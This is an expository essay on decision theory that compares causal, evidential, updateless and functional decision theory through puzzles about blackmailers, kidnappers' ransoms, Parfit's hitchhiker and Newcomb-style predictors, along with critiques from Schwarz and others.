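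One commenter raised the objection that Meacham expected, calling it obviously wrong to use an old prior when a better-informed probability is available. An updateless agent isn't supposed to choose its policy using the knowledge that Omega exists, so defenders can't rely on that knowledge to make No-mega much less likely than Omega. They need to argue that No-mega was already unlikely in the prior. This seems reasonable for a being invented to challenge the theory, but for real kidnappers and blackmailers the prior is as hard to work out as it was in Meacham's theory. Dai would go further and count every mathematically possible world.

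A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the updateless policy look better. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay after either result gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who cares only about the result she has seen gains nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done after the other result. It doesn't show that the man in Nesov's original case should pay, because once the coin has landed tails, he is certain to lose $100 if he pays. A timeless agent might also do well in the symmetrical version if she treats the two requests as the same problem, since she would then give the same answer to both.

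### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply policy choice to a threat that can still be carried out. An artificial agent has grown rich by trading shares. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent will do. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million.

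The researcher is very cautious, so he reads the code first and deploys the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. He then sends a message proving that the virus is in place and demanding the money. The agent chooses whether to pay after all this has happened.

A CDT agent that receives the message compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. An EDT agent also pays, since the virus is already there whatever the agent does. The researcher can foresee this, so he deploys the virus. If the agent's policy were to refuse, he would foresee that too and would not deploy the virus. An updateless agent scores the policy of paying at −$100 million and the policy of refusing at $0, so it refuses.

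Soares and Fallenstein admit that it may seem strange for an agent to ignore what it can see. They explain that the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether the virus is real or only part of the researcher's prediction. With a perfect predictor, a refuser never receives the message, so refusing costs it nothing. If the researcher mistakenly deployed the virus against refusers with probability e, refusing would cost $150 million × e on average, which is less than $100 million if e is below two thirds. But a refuser that did receive the message would lose $50 million more than if it had paid, and nothing it did then could make the researcher's mistake less likely.

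The result depends on the researcher being a selective threatener, who threatens only those he expects to pay. Against an indiscriminate threatener, who would deploy the virus regardless of what he expected, refusing scores −$150 million, so the updateless agent pays.

### What a causal agent would build

Before the researcher takes its code, a CDT agent can see that being disposed to pay will be expensive. CDT approves of rewriting itself to refuse, because this would cause the researcher to leave the agent alone after reading the new code. An agent certain that the theft was coming would pay up to $100 million for the ability to rewrite itself.

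Soares and Fallenstein then change the case so that the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code, a variant they call retro blackmail. The agent may still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, and he will take this into account when predicting what the agent will do. The agent can't change the copy, and CDT treats whatever the researcher concludes from it as independent of what the agent does now. The agent therefore sees these outcomes, in millions of dollars.

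| | He concludes that it will refuse | He concludes that it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| It stays as it is | 0 | −100 |

The agent does not rewrite itself, because doing so never helps and may cost it $50 million. The researcher works this out from the copy of the agent and blackmails it. If the agent were sure that the researcher would expect it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to prevent anyone from rewriting it. Yet if the agent's reasoning had led it to rewrite itself, the copy would have reasoned the same way, the researcher would have expected a refusal, and the agent would have lost nothing.

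Soares and Fallenstein use this to answer the suggestion that a CDT agent could improve its own decision theory. At a given time t, a CDT agent would build a successor that always does whatever would have been best to commit to at t, judged by what that commitment would have caused. The successor refuses a blackmailer who reads a version of its code from after t, but gives in to one who relies on a version from before t, even if he obtains it years later.

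A promise works the same way. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday, and on Wednesday a kidnapper holds it captive and wants a promise to pay later. If he judges the agent by how it has reasoned since Monday, he can trust the promise, because the agent will pay once it is free. If he judges it only by a copy made on Sunday, the agent will keep the money, because its Monday commitments could not have changed that copy. He can foresee this, so he doesn't release it.

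The successor is therefore much better off than an ordinary CDT agent, but it still treats two identical predictions differently depending on when the copy was made. A causal theorist can accept this, because the agent could have influenced only the later copy. Soares and Fallenstein take it to show that choosing policies isn't enough. An updateless agent that still judged policies by their causal effects would also pay in retro blackmail. To refuse, the agent has to take into account the logical connection between its own reasoning and the copy's.

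### Working out what would follow from a different choice

Nobody had a satisfactory account of these logical connections. Dai had assumed that the algorithm contained a "mathematical intuition" that could estimate them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a more exact version of UDT, which searches for mathematical proofs about what each policy would lead to. In retro blackmail, it starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, and looks for a policy that provably leads there. It can't prove that paying leads there, because a payer gets blackmailed. It chooses to refuse because it can prove that refusing leads there, since the researcher's copy would refuse too.

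They point out that this version can fail badly when it evaluates a simpler program. If a program always outputs "refuse", one can prove that it never pays. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption, so one can also prove that if the program paid, it would get the best possible outcome. The search might then recommend paying. The search avoids this error when it evaluates itself, but the example suggests that proofs of this kind don't capture what people mean by "what would have happened".

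Soares and Fallenstein describe another difficulty that bears directly on threats. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human knows that the agent can predict him, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The human gets nine dollars without binding himself in advance, and without being able to predict the agent nearly as well as it predicts him, because he expects it to adjust to whatever he does. A blackmailer who reasoned in the same way might send his threat without first checking whether his victim would pay.

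## Functional decision theory on hitchhikers, blackmail and ransom, 2017–2020

Functional decision theory (FDT) combines the main ideas of the timeless and updateless theories in a single rule that looks almost the same as CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in 2017 and applied it to problems about rescue and blackmail. Under FDT, a stranded traveller should pay the driver who rescued her, and the victim of a well-informed blackmailer should refuse. The released captive's case resembles both, since a promise saved her life but she made it to the person who was threatening her. Whether she should pay under FDT depends on how kidnappers choose their victims.

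### Choosing the output of a function

An FDT agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function. The function takes in her beliefs, her values and what she has observed, and returns an act. She asks which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. In the notation used earlier for CDT and EDT, the rule is

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

where F is her decision function, x is everything she has observed, and F(x) is the act that the function returns when she has observed x. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a paper that defends CDT, explains the theory as choosing what one's decision function should output while remembering that the same function may also be in use at other places and times.

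A CDT agent imagines setting the act itself, while an FDT agent imagines setting the output of its decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, summarises the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When an FDT agent imagines a different output, anything that depends on that output can change too, including a prediction someone made last week.

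The formula also treats observations differently. As in Dai's updateless theory, an observation is an input to the function and doesn't rule out any possibilities. Once the captive is home, she asks what the function should return at home instead of in the cell, but she still considers the possibility that she never got there. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as Dai's does, but they present the version that chooses single acts because it is simpler. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

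They call the relation between a choice and an accurate prediction of it subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function, like the two calculators in Yudkowsky's earlier paper, both depend subjunctively on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

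A prediction can be reliable without depending on the agent's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her decision. Similarly, suppose 99% of teachers keep their promises, and a kidnapper who knows this frees every teacher he takes. He is nearly always right about teachers, but under FDT a teacher he has freed should keep her money, because he never considered how she herself would decide.

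The captive therefore needs to know how the kidnapper formed his opinion of her, as well as how often he is right. FDT doesn't provide a way to find this out. Its formula requires a graph of what depends on what, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such a graph from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that nobody has a full account of when two different procedures are similar enough for one to depend on the other. This matters a great deal when the kidnapper is a human guessing from her face and tone of voice.

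FDT also inherits the updateless theory's difficulty in saying what would have followed from a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a captive who has already worked out that her function returns "pay" still has to say what would have happened if it had returned "refuse". In the standard puzzles everyone can agree on what she should say, because the predictions are accurate by stipulation.

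### The driver who detects lies

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the desert story, the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. They don't say whether he also mistakes honest promises for lies. If he makes both mistakes equally often, the traveller's expected losses are:

Pay: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 10,990

Refuse: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

She should pay. If the driver never doubts an honest traveller, paying costs only 1,000 and the case for it is slightly stronger. She makes the same comparison in the city as she would have made in the desert.

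The driver doesn't have to be nearly this good. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives him an accuracy of 70% and finds that paying costs 300,700 on average while refusing costs 700,000. If p is the driver's accuracy, L the loss from being left to die and R the reward, the traveller should pay whenever

p > L / (2L − R)

With the usual figures, he needs an accuracy of about 50.03%, slightly better than a coin toss. The accuracy he needs rises with the price. If he wanted half of what her life was worth to her, she should pay only if he was right more than two thirds of the time.

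Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where the chooser can see into both boxes. In the form they use, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that she will leave the $1,000 when she sees that both boxes are full. An agent who would leave it wins $990,010 on average, while one who would take both boxes wins $11,000. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these people are responding to how the stories are told. In the box story they picture a heap of money about to be left behind, and in the driver story they picture a death in the desert. Failing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation aren't worth much.

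The released captive is a useful comparison because she has no reason to be grateful. If people lose the inclination to pay once the driver becomes a kidnapper, it probably came from gratitude. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion of these intuitions, but it would also mean that the popular view that the hitchhiker should pay the driver is poor evidence for FDT.

Topper argues that paying makes sense even when nobody will ever hear about it. Game theorists usually say that a person keeps a promise against her immediate interest to build a reputation that will benefit her later. But people can partly see what others intend, so Topper argues that planning a betrayal can damage a person's reputation immediately. A traveller who is willing to cheat the driver in town looks less trustworthy in the desert. Secrecy prevents the captive from gaining a reputation by paying, but it doesn't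 rule out the impression of her that got her released. A causal theorist can accept this description, but will add that the impression came from what the captive was like in the cell, and that nothing she does at home can improve it.

Topper prefers to settle the matter by experiment and simulates a population of 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent faces the transparent boxes 100 times, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The program then copies some of the agents that earned the most and deletes some of those that earned the least. FDT agents soon take over, even if the population starts with none and they first appear through random mutation. When Topper picks the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly comes to dominate in three of six runs. The lowest accuracy in those three is 68.9%.

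The simulation shows that a tendency to pay spreads where predictors reward it. Parfit would have expected this, but he thought that acting on a useful disposition could still be irrational. The simulated world also has no kidnappers who seek out people known to pay, and a tendency to keep promises might do much worse in a world with them.

### The blackmailer with a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt their blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein's story of the researcher and the market virus. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then learns from a letter that the program is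 running.

As with the virus, CDT and EDT recommend that the victim pay, while FDT and the updateless theory recommend that he refuse. If his function returns "pay" when he sees the letter, he loses 1,000, and if it returns "refuse", the blackmailer never runs the program and he loses nothing.

Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 900 on average, which is still less than the 1,000 he would lose by being someone who pays. Refusing is better as long as the chance of a mistake is less than the demand divided by the damage, which here is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent would pay if the chance were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only 110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%, at which it would cost 1,100.

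This makes small demands harder to refuse. The victim should refuse a demand for 10,000 unless the blackmailer makes mistakes more than 1% of the time, but he should pay a demand for 100 unless her error rate is below 0.01%.

FDT still advises refusing once the victim has the letter. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser who receives a letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him, and he loses 1,000,000 when he could have lost 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because being an agent who refuses is advantageous on average. Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill both reject that reasoning.

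Yudkowsky and Soares defend the step partly by pointing out that a CDT agent also has to imagine something impossible. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a victim who is going to pay can consider refusing only by imagining that she made one. An FDT agent instead imagines that the letter in front of him never came. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is just practical, since the FDT agent doesn't get blackmailed. This reply is reasonable when the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but weaker when she is wrong 0.09% of the time. A refuser holding a letter is then in a situation that can really occur, and he is right to think that sending 1,000 would stop the program.

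*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a better argument against treating predictions as fixed, using a case it credits to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will die if Death is in the same city. Death chose a city yesterday by perfectly predicting where the man would go. A stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, for $1. If the man uses the coin to choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Otherwise, he will certainly die.

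The man values his life at $1,000. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so he must think at least one of the two cities gives him a 50% or better chance of surviving, which is worth at least $500 to him. He values the coin at $499 after paying for it, so he turns it down, even though he knows that everyone who turns it down dies.

This is very hard to defend, although *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might buy the coin. An EDT agent also buys it, so the case doesn't favour FDT over EDT. The man also doesn't know where Death is, whereas the captive knows that she is at home, so someone could consistently buy the coin and keep the ransom.

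### A letter about termites

EDT and CDT agree that the captive should keep her money, but they disagree about another kind of blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for 1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. The problem is known as XOR blackmail because "exactly one of these" is an exclusive or.

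| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter. She loses 1,000,000. | She gets the letter and loses 1,000. |
| **She would refuse** | She gets the letter and loses 1,000,000. | No letter. She loses nothing. |

Suppose she has received the letter and follows EDT. She pays, because she can't have termites given that she pays and must have them given that she refuses, so she expects to lose 1,000 by paying and 1,000,000 by refusing. If she follows CDT, she refuses, because sending money can't remove termites.

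FDT also tells her to refuse, though for a different reason. The output of her function affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether her house has termites. If the chance of termites is 5%, being someone who pays costs 50,950 on average and being someone who refuses costs 50,000. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer 1,000 even when no letter arrives, which makes paying look slightly worse than it is but doesn't affect the answer.)

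The original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, shows how expensive EDT's mistake can be. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends it the same kind of letter, asking for $100 million. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. An EDT agent pays in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal, and loses $100.2 million on average.

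Even if an EDT agent knows perfectly well that she is inclined to pay, she still has a reason to do so, because the letter guarantees that paying goes with having no termites. Defenders of EDT often say that it gives bad advice only to agents who don't know themselves well, since an agent who already knows her inclinations learns nothing more about the world by acting on them. That defence works in some other puzzles, but not in this one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent refuses to pay only if she gives paying a probability of zero.

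The letter isn't a threat in the usual sense, since the sender doesn't propose to do anything to her house. He has only arranged for her payment to be good news. Under FDT she refuses, because being someone who pays would only bring her letters, whereas it gets the stranded traveller out of the desert.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The driver, after the rescue** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
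| **The blackmailer's program** | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| **The termite letter** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### What the captive should do under FDT

The released captive can't use FDT to decide whether to pay until she specifies how kidnappers behave. Suppose there are two kinds of kidnapper and she can't tell them apart.

1. Indiscriminate kidnappers take her with probability b, whatever they expect her to do.
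2. Selective kidnappers take her with probability s if they expect her to keep a promise to pay, and otherwise leave her alone.
3. Both kinds predict her accurately. They free her if she will pay and leave her to die if she won't.
4. The ransom is R, her death would be a loss of L, and being held captive costs her nothing in itself.

When she imagines her function returning "refuse" at home, she has to change everything that depends on this output. No kidnapper would have released her, and a selective one would never have taken her. The number of kidnappers of each kind stays the same, because it doesn't depend on what she decides. Her expected losses are therefore:

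Keep the promise: (b + s) × R

Break the promise: b × L

She should keep her promise if s/b is less than L/R − 1, which is 999 when the ransom R is 1,000 and the loss L is 1,000,000.

| Indiscriminate (b) | Selective (s) | Cost of keeping promises | Cost of breaking them | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 10 | 1,000 | Pay |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | About 10 | 1 | Keep the money |

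In the first example, nine out of ten kidnappers who would take her are selective, but she should still pay. The ransom is so small compared with her life that even a modest risk of being killed by an indiscriminate kidnapper outweighs the extra kidnappings her honesty attracts. In the second example, indiscriminate kidnappers are so rare that she does better to be someone who wouldn't keep a promise to pay, even though she would die if one of them took her.

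FDT takes account only of how the other person's conduct depends on the victim's policy, and not of how wicked that person is. It treats an indiscriminate kidnapper the same as the driver in the desert, because neither put the victim in danger in the hope that she would pay. If drivers punctured the tyres of travellers known to be honest and then offered them a lift, FDT would treat those drivers as selective kidnappers. Cicero, by contrast, thought a promise to a pirate was void because of what a pirate is, and Chwang thought a coerced promise was void because of how the coercer got it.

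The threshold of 999 is probably too high for a real captive, because being kidnapped is terrible even for someone who gets home. If captivity and the ransom together are a loss of 51,000, as in the examples used for Gauthier's test, she should keep her promise only if s/b is less than about 18.6. In the first example she should still pay, because her average loss would be 510 if she kept her promises and 1,000 if she broke them. But it would now take far fewer selective kidnappers to change the answer.

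### When she can tell kidnappers apart

The captive could do better still if she could tell the two kinds of kidnapper apart. She would keep promises to indiscriminate kidnappers and break promises to selective ones. The selective kidnappers would foresee this and leave her alone, so her expected loss would be b × R. In the first example, again ignoring the cost of captivity, that is 1 instead of 10.

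This policy depends on her being very good at telling the two kinds of kidnapper apart. Suppose she has a 1% chance of mistaking an indiscriminate kidnapper for a selective one. If she does, he foresees that she won't pay, and she dies. This risk adds almost 10 to her expected loss, bringing it to 10.99, so paying everybody would be slightly better. With these figures, distinguishing between kidnappers is worthwhile only if she makes this mistake less than about 0.9% of the time. A selective kidnapper would also have an obvious reason to pose as an indiscriminate one.

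Gauthier's 1994 test can also imply that a captive should keep the money if her kidnapper chose her for her honesty, but only if she really had a policy of keeping promises. Under FDT, it makes no difference whether she had thought about kidnappers before.

### When kidnappers make mistakes

Kidnappers may be bad at judging whether a captive will pay, bad at choosing victims, or both. If they can't judge her promises, she has less reason to keep them. An indiscriminate kidnapper who only guesses is as likely to free a promise-breaker as a promise-keeper, so she gains nothing by being honest and should not pay. The driver's formula also applies to an indiscriminate kidnapper, so when the ransom is small, she should pay even if he judges promises only a little better than chance.

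If selective kidnappers are bad at choosing victims, however, she has more reason to pay. Let e be the chance that one of them wrongly expects a promise-breaker to pay and takes her. Suppose he discovers the truth while he is holding her and leaves her to die. Breaking promises now costs

(b + e × s) × L

Selective kidnappers who make a mistake are as dangerous to a promise-breaker as indiscriminate ones. In the second example, where FDT recommended keeping the money, an error rate of 1% raises the loss from breaking promises from 1 to 101, so she should pay. The recommendation changes at an error rate of about 0.09%. Without indiscriminate kidnappers, it would change at 0.1%, the same rate as for the victim of the blackmailer's program.

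What happens after the mistake also matters. If the kidnapper never discovers it, he lets her go and she keeps the money. She then loses only the time she spent in captivity, so his error gives her little reason to become someone who pays. A captive would need to know all of this about kidnappers in general before she could apply FDT with any confidence, and real victims don't know most of it.

### Three arguments for following the rule

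Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT's advice in the driver's case and the transparent boxes with three arguments. One is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act as if one were bound. This applies to the boxes because CDT and EDT agents who knew what was coming would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Real commitments take foresight and often cost money, and an FDT agent doesn't need them. Topper calls this costless commitment. The better the other party can predict the agent, the closer the agent's private reasoning comes to a public promise.

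Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. They report that two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. An FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter, by contrast, doesn't want to switch temporarily to CDT and pay, because he thinks that an agent who would do that would receive more letters. This shows only that his view is consistent, and a causal theorist will say that once the letter has arrived, switching would save him 999,000.

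Another argument starts from a principle economists generally accept, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. EDT violates this principle. An EDT agent wins $990,000 on average if she can't see into the boxes, but if she can, she takes both and averages only $11,000, so she would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent averages $10 more when she can see, because she can take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the second box is empty. This is a good argument against EDT, but not against CDT in this case, since a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them.

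Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the argument from utility, which is that FDT agents get more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, a competent predictor can see that these agents will leave the $1,000, so they nearly always find the second box full. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that any parent would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They find it strange to suppose that some other theory is correct, since parents would then have to hide its textbooks from their children for the children's own good.

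Parfit would not have found this strange, since he thought a true theory of rationality could be bad for people who believed it. A parent who follows CDT can also hope that her daughter will be someone who pays rescuers, because that disposition would cause people to rescue her. The argument succeeds only if the correct theory has to be the one whose followers do best, and the two sides disagree about that.

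### Which problems are fair?

No decision theory's followers can do best in every problem. Somebody could invent a problem in which a predictor gives $1,000,000 to people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would conclude that people should choose alphabetically. Causal theorists such as Joyce say that Newcomb's problem is like this, because the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

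Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem, is unfair. Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on whether the agent will take one box, not on her reasons. The released captive's problem is fair too, since the kidnapper cares only whether she will send the money, not whether she would do it out of honesty, superstition or decision theory.

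Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the fairness condition exactly. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. They think the fair comparison would have the CDT agent face a copy of herself, but they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. They also don't prove that FDT does best in fair problems, and say only that they haven't managed to construct one in which it loses.

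The condition obscures a more basic disagreement about what counts as behaviour. If a kidnapper accurately predicts that his captive would refuse to pay once she was home, she dies because of what she would have done in a situation that never came about. FDT's defenders count that hypothetical refusal as part of how she behaves in the problem. A causal theorist can say that the kidnapper is responding to her disposition, and that nobody should judge an act by the rewards for a disposition.

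*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows how much depends on the way fairness is defined. It assumes that agents have correct models of their situation and that their decision theory affects their utility only through the act it recommends. Under these assumptions, which sound much like fairness, CDT does better than EDT, and a third theory, which the paper calls PDT, does best. But taken literally, the second assumption rules out Newcomb's problem and the released captive's case, because the prediction affects the agent before she acts. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition allows both cases because it lets the outcome depend on an accurate prediction of the act as well as on the act itself.

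## The case against refusing and paying on policy, 2018–2023

FDT recommends refusing some blackmailers who can still do damage and paying some kidnappers who no longer can. Its critics object that in both cases the agent accepts an avoidable loss because of something that has already happened. One critic, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and in 2018 Schwarz published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*.

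### One dollar to avoid ruin

In Schwarz's main example, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone.

Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse rarely receive such demands, but Schwarz can't see how this matters to someone who has just received one. In his words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

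If ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer has less than a one in a million chance of mistakenly threatening a refuser. A commenter on Schwarz's post complained in 2022 that Schwarz had ignored this, and that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. Schwarz correctly replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing $1. But readers who find refusal absurd may be picturing an ordinary blackmailer, who makes far more mistakes than that, and an FDT agent would also pay her the dollar.

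A high share of payers among a blackmailer's victims doesn't show that he can predict who will pay. Suppose he threatens everyone in a town of 10,000 people, and all but ten of them pay. Then 99.9% of his victims are payers, but he hasn't predicted anything, and being someone who refuses doesn't protect anyone from him. This distinction came up in a 2023 debate between two bloggers, omnizoid, a critic of FDT, and Heighn, a defender. omnizoid described a blackmailer who has only a one in a googol (10^100) chance of threatening someone who wouldn't pay. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* that an FDT agent refuses if this figure describes how well the blackmailer predicts, but pays if he threatens everybody and hardly anyone refuses.

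### Which agents to compare

Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents get more of what they want depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have received a blackmail demand, those who follow CDT do much better than those who follow FDT. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the people who never received a demand because the blackmailer expected them to refuse.

The same is true of released captives. Suppose a kidnapper who judges promises with 99% accuracy takes 1,000 women who would pay from home and 1,000 who wouldn't. Of the payers, 990 get home and send him the money. Only ten of the others get home, each 1,000 richer than any payer who survived. Comparing only the women who got home makes breaking the promise look like the better choice, but that comparison leaves out the 990 promise-breakers who died.

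Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how well agents following each theory choose across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better. His point is that none of the women at home is choosing whether to survive, though it does seem strange to measure success by counting only them when the promise they made is the reason most of them survived.

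Even the population average depends on what else is in the world. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon offers someone a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take both or only the opaque one. The demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he thinks she would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes here, but those who would also have taken both in the original get $1,001,000, and the rest get $1,000.

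This problem is unfair under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payout depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no less fair than the original, since the demon in both problems rewards people for a disposition. He adds that nobody knows which of the two they are more likely to face.

The released captive could meet a similar demon, such as a rich man who hates ransoms and gives 1,000,000 to anyone he correctly judges would cheat a kidnapper. If she is as likely to meet him as to be kidnapped, then she gains as much from him by being a promise-breaker as she loses by it when kidnapped, and she also saves the ransom. A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. This is surely true, and it is a good reason to want to be trustworthy. But it is a fact about the world,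 so a causal theorist can want to be trustworthy for the same reason.

### A father who reasoned the same way

So far, the FDT agent's reward has come from someone's opinion of her, but Schwarz's Procreation case removes this feature. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, there is a good chance he would never have been born, and he would much rather be miserable than not exist.

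Suppose a man deciding whether to have children values a happy childless life at 1,000, a life made miserable by children at 900, and never existing at 0. Let q be the probability that his father faced the same choice. Under CDT he should have no children, because he already exists and 1,000 is more than 900. Under FDT, as Schwarz understands it, having children is worth 900 and having none is worth 1,000 × (1 − q), so he should have them if q is above 10%.

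Heighn says the case is unfair because it makes the father an FDT agent, and offers a version in which the father follows CDT instead. Heighn claims that an FDT agent would then live happily without children, while a CDT agent would not exist. This seems mistaken, because a father who follows CDT would have no children, so neither agent would exist. If he had a son by accident, the son would stay childless and be equally happy whichever theory he followed.

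Heighn's other version is better. In it, each father follows the same theory as his son, so FDT sons exist and are miserable, while CDT sons are never born. With the values above, an FDT father and son get 900 each, and a CDT father gets 1,000. The FDT family has the higher total, but the CDT family has the higher average among people who exist, so this version doesn't settle which theory does better either.

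Several commenters also objected that the father faced the same choice only if he too believed that he owed his existence to an FDT father, and likewise for the grandfather, so the story needs an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he had only given the son reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. That is enough to show what FDT recommends to a man with this belief. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only when the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the son's may not be.

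A kidnapping version avoids the endless line of ancestors. Years ago, the kidnapper released a woman who promised to pay him afterward, and she did. He now releases her daughter because he trusts the family, without considering the daughter's own character. Under FDT, the daughter should pay if she knows that her mother reasoned exactly as she does, because if she refused, her mother would have refused too. A causal theorist who thinks being trustworthy is useful can't say that the daughter's own trustworthiness got her released. Someone who thinks she should keep the money here, but should pay if the kidnapper had judged her directly, probably cares more about the effects of the daughter's character than about logical dependence.

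### Supposing that a function returned something else

FDT requires the daughter to consider what would have happened if a mathematical function had returned a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open problem. Schwarz thinks it is much worse, because there is no good model of how to suppose something mathematically impossible.

Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, but usually to derive a contradiction. If the captive's function in fact returns "pay" and she supposes in this way that it returned "refuse", she can conclude both that the kidnapper would have left her to die and that he would have driven her home, because anything follows from a contradiction.

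Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. Someone who is certain of a set of axioms should also be certain of whatever follows from them, and the function's real output follows from the axioms of arithmetic. To suppose that the output was different, the agent would have to remain certain of the axioms while supposing that one of their consequences was false. Yudkowsky and Soares had said they could adapt a theorem of Joyce's that derives causal decision theory from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

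It is also unclear what else the captive should imagine changing when she imagines her decision function returning a different output. The same function might also lead her to repay her bank loans. If imagining that it returns "refuse" for the ransom means imagining that she defaults on the loans too, FDT might recommend paying the kidnapper because of the advantages of good credit.

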